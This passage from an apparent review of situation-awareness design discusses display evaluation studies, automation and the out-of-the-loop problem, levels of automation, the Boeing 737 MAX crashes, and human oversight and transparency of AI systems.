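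Studies at four centres found that specialists spent only 7% to 11% of their time looking at monitors that showed current conditions. Another team visited 21 centres and found that specialists at 6 of them did no primary monitoring with the remote system and learned of failures when somebody phoned. Truitt and Ahlstrom caution that observers may have missed some monitoring, because a specialist talking to a colleague can still listen for an alarm.

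A screen that followed the principles would be organized around the goal of keeping air traffic services running. An overview of the region would show which services were available. Beside a fault such as a failed radar, it would show the effect on traffic (Level 2) and the expected time of repair (Level 3). One map would show approaching storms and the sites in their path, and each repair would appear with the nearby technicians and parts. Truitt and Ahlstrom recommended part of this, that the FAA consolidate the monitoring systems so that specialists could integrate the data more easily.

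A better screen would have solved only part of the problem. The team that visited the 21 centres blamed the lack of monitoring on poor training, managers who had not assigned the duty, a failure to tell specialists when a site came online, and distrust of the system's accuracy. Only the last two are clearly matters for a display designer. Truitt and Ahlstrom wrote in 2000 that nobody had examined SA in this kind of work, and called for a pilot study. Without a measurement of SA, the case illustrates the principles but is not evidence that they work.

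### Testing displays designed for SA

The design process ends with measurement because following the book's principles does not guarantee that a design will work as intended. Endsley, Bolté and Jones write in *Evaluating Design Concepts* that research on new technologies lags behind the technologies, and that the resulting design is "often not fully deterministic". Two teams could follow every principle and build different screens, and some features will disappoint their designers.

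The best-tested example is Visual Patient, a hospital display that Tscholl and colleagues developed at University Hospital Zurich, drawing partly on Endsley's work. It shows the patient's measurements as an animated figure. The skin turns purple when oxygen is low, ice crystals appear when the body is cold, and the figure has a separate state for a missing measurement. The designers concede that the figure reduces hundreds of possible values to two or three categories, and that the version in their early studies could not show trends. They intend the figure to supplement the numbers.

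Köhler, Ebensperger and colleagues (2026), in *Using a Wearable-Based Animated Patient Avatar to Improve Patients' Perception*, tested an animated patient figure for wearable devices on 67 hospital patients. They randomly assigned each patient to the figure or to a conventional display of numbers and a heart trace. After a training video, patients saw four scenarios for six seconds each and then recalled whether each of six vital signs was too low, normal or too high. The median score was 67% with the figure and 46% with the conventional display.

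Judgements of heart rhythm, oxygen and temperature improved greatly, but there was no significant gain for heart rate, breathing rate or blood pressure. The display showed the first three through features that are easy to tell apart, such as lightning flashes, a change of skin colour or ice crystals. It showed the other three by how fast something moved or how full the body looked, which is probably harder to judge in six seconds. So presenting Level 2 information directly seems to help when the picture is unambiguous, but designers can't tell from the principle alone which pictures will be.

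The test also favoured the figure, because the questions used almost the same categories as the display. The patients who used the figure were younger, with a median age of 36 against 45, and younger patients scored higher, although older patients also scored higher with the figure. The participants were patients, who lack the trained mental models of clinical staff.

Professionals have shown similar gains in computer tests. In *Avatar-based patient monitoring improves information transfer, diagnostic confidence and reduces perceived workload*, 25 nurses and 25 physicians used both kinds of display. They assessed 25% more items correctly with the figure and reported less workload. The display's developers ran this study too.

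The results are less clear when staff have to treat a simulated patient. In *User Perceptions of Different Vital Signs Monitor Modalities During High-Fidelity Simulation*, 52 teams handled anaesthesia emergencies. Teams with the figure and the numbers side by side performed no worse than teams with the numbers alone, and using the figure made people more likely to name the correct cause of the emergency. The figure seems to have improved comprehension, but the experiment did not show that it improved performance. In a related eye-tracking study, *Visual Attention of Anesthesia Providers in Simulated Anesthesia Emergencies*, people with both displays looked at the figure less than at the numbers. The researchers suggest that people took in the figure quickly and then spent longer checking the exact value.

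All these studies test a whole display, so they can't show which principle caused an improvement. A failure would be equally hard to interpret, because a defender of the principles could always say that the designers had applied them badly. The ranking of displays can also depend on the situation. *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* compared three displays for partly self-driving cars. One display produced the highest SAGAT accuracy overall, but the three did not differ significantly in scenarios of medium complexity.

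A fairer test of a principle would keep the display the same and change only the kind of information on it. *Information, assessment, or decision*, a driving-simulator study, came close by giving drivers feedback aimed at different stages of their thinking. On average, drivers rated their own awareness between 4.7 and 4.8 out of 7 in every condition, including the one with no feedback. This counts against the idea that interpreted information is better than raw information, but self-ratings are a poor measure of SA, and SAGAT questions might have given a different result.

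## Principles for automation and AI

When a machine takes over part of an operator's work, she has to supervise it, and supervisors tend to notice a machine's failures late and take over slowly. This out-of-the-loop problem is harder to prevent through design than clutter or false alarms, because it arises partly from automation that works well.

### Feedback, vigilance and engagement

In testimony in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Endsley traces the problem to poor displays, weak vigilance and passive engagement.

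Automation often removes feedback. Fly-by-wire aircraft, which replace the mechanical link between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces with electronic signals, took away cues pilots had used to tell whether the system was working. Endsley argues that a pilot supervising automation needs more information than one flying by hand, although some engineers assume the opposite, because the supervising pilot has to follow the aircraft, the automation, and the evidence about how far to trust the automation.

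People are also bad at watching for rare events, and trusting the machine makes them worse. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, describes a simulator study of 18 airline pilots by Casner and Schooler. The pilots reported that 21% of their thoughts were unrelated to the task when a flight went to plan, compared with 7% when it did not.

Passive engagement is harder to fix. Someone who watches a task tends to understand it less well than someone who performs it, even with a good display. Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in 1995, using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. They compared five levels of control:

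| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Decides and acts |
| Decision support | Suggests | Decides and acts |
| Consensual AI | Decides and acts | Must agree first |
| Monitored AI | Decides and acts | Can veto |
| Full automation | Decides and acts | Nothing |

When the expert system failed, people with low SA took longer to make decisions. Gawron reports that the percentage of correct responses was highest with manual control and lowest with full automation. People using the automation still perceived the data but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris thought passive processing was the most likely cause, because poor feedback or inattention should have harmed perception too.

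### The automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley described an "automation conundrum": as automation does more and becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it have lower SA and are less likely to be able to take over when needed. She explains this with her human-autonomy system oversight model. Operators trust reliable automation, so they give it less attention and turn to other tasks. They also become less engaged as the automation does more. Both effects lower the SA they need to notice a failure and respond correctly. Designers can influence the outcome through the interface and the way they divide the work, including how much detail the operator controls. A drone operator, for example, might steer the aircraft, choose a prepared manoeuvre or only set a goal.

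More reliable automation can still be safer overall. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year and its overseer catches 90, leaving 10. If engineers cut the failures to 10, she could miss all of them and the result would be no worse. But if she had caught 99 of the 100, missing even 2 of the remaining 10 would be worse than before. The conundrum is therefore most serious where human oversight used to work very well, as in airline flying.

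Designers can also stop relying on a human overseer, but only if the automation can handle its own failures safely. In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley (2018) argued that self-driving cars would need an alert driver until they could outperform people without help. Waymo's test cars drove an average of 5,596 miles between disengagements in 2017, whereas human drivers averaged 491,641 miles between crashes. These figures are not directly comparable, because most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. Waymo has since removed the driver from its robotaxis.

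A person who must take over from automation needs time to do so. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that people need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking control of an automated vehicle. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 750 metres in that time.

### What the book advises

Endsley and Jones first advise designers to automate only where necessary. Operators must understand and monitor each automated function, so automating an easy task may create more work for them than it saves. Under the FAA's stricter design standard, designers should automate a function only if this improves performance without reducing human involvement or SA. Taken literally, that would rule out most automation, which is usually meant to reduce human involvement.

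The book recommends automating routine actions over automating judgement. A pilot who lets the autopilot hold an altitude still has to choose the altitude, which keeps her thinking about the flight. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) only partly supports this. Thirty people performed a simulated control task in which the automation sometimes failed. Automating the execution of actions improved performance most while the automation worked, but it also made recovery from failures worse. SA was higher when the computer chose among the options, which is the opposite of what the principle implies.

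Keeping the operator in control means she can always override the machine, because she is responsible for the outcome and may have information the software lacks. It also means giving her a real part in the work, because otherwise she may not notice when she needs to override it.

Modes often cause confusion, so the book recommends using few of them, making the current one obvious, and keeping the automation's behaviour consistent across them. These recommendations apply the earlier advice on complexity to a machine that can change mode without a command.

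Endsley and Jones also warn against long queues of automated tasks. An operator who programs an hour of work in advance has little reason to look at the system until the hour is over. With shorter queues, she returns more often to check whether the plan still suits the situation, but if requests for approval are frequent, she may start approving them without thinking.

Finally, the automation should be transparent, so that an operator can see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Knowing what it will do next matters most for taking over, because a pilot who knows that the aircraft is about to level off can intervene before it does.

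### Why advice can make decisions worse

The book recommends supporting the operator's situation awareness rather than suggesting decisions, because of the "decision-support dilemma". An operator who sees a machine's advice first may anchor on it, starting from the machine's answer and looking for reasons to accept it. Her judgement is then no longer an independent check on that advice.

Suppose a diagnostic aid is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, a doctor working alone is wrong in 20, and their errors are unrelated. If she makes her own diagnosis first, both will be wrong in only 2 cases, and disagreement will alert her to the aid's other 8 errors. If she sees the advice first and anchoring keeps her from objecting to half of those 8, then 6 of the aid's errors will go undetected. She may still do better than she would alone, but she loses much of the benefit of having two opinions.

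In their experiment, Endsley and Kaber similarly found that performance was worse when people and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. One remedy is for the system to comment on a decision after the operator has made it. Another is to let her test her own plan and see its likely consequences. Both take time, so they suit treatment planning better than collision avoidance, where the delay could be more dangerous than anchoring.

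### Levels of automation and their critics

Levels of automation describe how much of a task the machine performs. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced a scale of these levels in 1978. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens listed ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts without human involvement. They also divided tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated at one stage and manual at another.

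With adaptive automation, the level of automation changes during the work. The machine might take over routine tasks when an operator is overloaded and return them when she is in danger of losing situation awareness. A review for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation, although research was limited. But the operator must keep track of which tasks the machine is doing, so each change of level could cause mode confusion.

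Critics doubt that levels of automation are much use to designers. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote Sheridan himself as saying that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich object that levels focus on dividing up the work, when designers should start from how people and machines depend on each other. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, describes their alternative, co-active design, in which designers analyze this interdependence to help decide what to automate. For instance, two delivery robots might have the same level of automation, but only one might let its supervisor correct a bad route while it is moving.

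Jamieson and Skraaning's more damaging objection, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, is that the levels predict little in complex work. The main evidence for the levels was Linda Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis of 18 studies, but only four of those studies used participants who were not students. In these four, Jamieson and Skraaning found no consistent relationship between the level of automation and performance, and no relationship with SA in the three that examined it. In their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator, SA rose with the level of automation, and the effect was large.

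That result counts against a simple reading of Endsley and Kiris. Perhaps automating procedures gave trained operators more time to look at the plant, while people with less knowledge had nothing useful to do with that time. One study can't settle this, but it means designers should not assume a loss of SA from the level of automation alone.

Jamieson and Skraaning also report that practitioners have tried using levels of automation and given them up. Several airlines wrote policies around a fixed hierarchy of levels, then dropped it because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that cannot be ranked from lowest to highest. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

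In her 2018 reply, Endsley defended the level of automation as a key part of design but accepted that designers need a broader model. In her oversight model, the level is one variable alongside the interface and other factors. This is sensible because someone has to decide what the machine will do and needs words for the choices, but this doesn't show that the levels can predict how professionals will perform. *Designing by Degree* gives the levels a more modest role as part of a shared language for designers, combined with patterns for how people and machines work as a team.

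### Six months in a Tesla

For a study published in 2017, Endsley drove a Tesla Model S for six months and recorded her experiences with its automation and her own SA. She found problems with training, distraction, confusion about modes, and unexpected interactions between modes. She also found it hard to form an accurate mental model of the car.

The automation reduced the driver's work and also changed it. Instead of steering continuously, she made separate decisions about when to turn features on, adjust them or take over. Some of these decisions were more complex than the ones they replaced, because she had to judge both the road and the software's ability to handle it. Her SA became more variable rather than steadily declining, which suggests that tests should look at the worst moments as well as the average.

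Endsley later rated the car against the principles of SA-oriented design. A design team could use the principles as a checklist in the same way, but her ratings are weak evidence that the principles are correct. She was the only driver, had written the principles herself, and was assessing her own awareness, which people do poorly. Still, she knew more than almost any other driver about mode confusion and experienced it anyway, so training alone is unlikely to prevent it.

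### The Boeing 737 MAX

In her 2019 testimony, Endsley applied the same ideas to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing had given the 737 MAX larger engines and added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On a Lion Air flight in 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019, MCAS acted repeatedly on false readings from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

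Endsley compared the design of MCAS, an automated flight control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, with seven principles covering reliability, control, transparency, training, workload and alarms. MCAS relied on one sensor, so a single fault could set it off. A version for a US Air Force tanker compared two sensors and engaged only once rather than repeatedly. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim on a 737, but it did not stop MCAS.

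The cockpit had no display showing that MCAS was operating, and the pilots' manuals did not mention it. Boeing sold a display of the sensor's reading as an optional extra. The bad sensor also triggered competing alerts about disagreements in airspeed and altitude, and the Lion Air crew followed them to checklists that could not solve the problem.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. Endsley cited a NASA study in which pilots had an 86% chance of responding correctly to "textbook" emergencies they had trained for, but only a 7% chance with ones they had not trained for. At the hearing, Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, described an FAA analysis made after the first crash. The analysis predicted as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even though it assumed that 99 of 100 crews would respond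 correctly within ten seconds.

Endsley argued that following established principles could have prevented the accidents. She analyzed them after investigators had identified what went wrong, which made it much easier to choose the principles that matter. The tanker design is better evidence because it shows that a safer arrangement already existed. The case also doesn't illustrate the conundrum very well, because the pilots had no way to watch MCAS work and had not become complacent from months of doing so.

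One part of her account is more speculative. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS, but the aircraft was flying so fast that trimming it by hand was very difficult. Endsley thought they had probably lost awareness of their airspeed because they relied on the automatic throttle. Nobody measured their SA, so she had to infer it from the accident, and critics of the concept consider this kind of inference circular. The crew may have known their speed but been too busy holding the nose up to reduce it.

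### Systems that learn

MCAS followed fixed rules that Boeing could have explained in a manual. An AI system that learns from data may have no such rules to explain, and its developers may change its behaviour every few weeks, so an operator can't learn it once and rely on that mental model for years. The 2025 edition of the book covers AI in the same chapter as older automation, which fits Endsley's view that AI has the same problems as older automation, along with new ones.

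Endsley set out five of the new problems in a 2023 article on the "ironies of AI", which Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, has presented to its industry. One is that AI is still not very intelligent. This no longer holds as a general statement, since AI systems now solve research problems that had defeated experts. The other four are more lasting because they get worse as AI improves. More capable and adaptive systems are harder for people to understand and compensate for, and their limits and biases are harder to see. Their fluent language also makes their reliability harder to judge.

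Bias can pass from the machine to the person. If a medical system was trained mostly on data from younger patients, it may underestimate a disease in older ones, and a doctor who anchors on its advice will repeat the mistake. Her agreement will then look like independent confirmation. Asking her to approve each diagnosis does little good unless she can tell which kinds of patients the training data covered least.

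In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley distinguishes transparency, which concerns the present and future, from explanations, which mainly cover what the AI did and help people build mental models. For example, if a car has not detected a parked lorry, the driver needs to see that immediately, because an explanation after the crash would help only with later drives.

People working with AI need to know about the task, the AI, and how they and the AI are sharing the work. Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) provides a framework for the information that people and AI should share. Sharing it would let each notice when the other had missed something, but it also gives the person more to monitor.

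The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports wide agreement that AI should be transparent enough for people to oversee it. The experimental evidence on transparency is mixed. Jessie Chen, Kimberly Stowers and their colleagues found that people performed better when they could see more of an AI agent's reasoning and expectations. But in a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

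Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. Many of these experiments involved separate decisions, such as classifying an image, so they are weaker evidence about supervising a ship or a power station. Still, they suggest that designers should test whether an explanation helps people catch more of the AI's mistakes, instead of asking people whether they like it or feel that they understand.

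An operator who understands the AI perfectly may still be unable to stop it. Saghafian and colleagues treat oversight as going beyond transparency because it also requires the authority and the means to intervene. For example, a supervisor who sees that a remotely operated ship is heading for a rock still needs a working control link, enough time to turn, and an employer who will back her decision.
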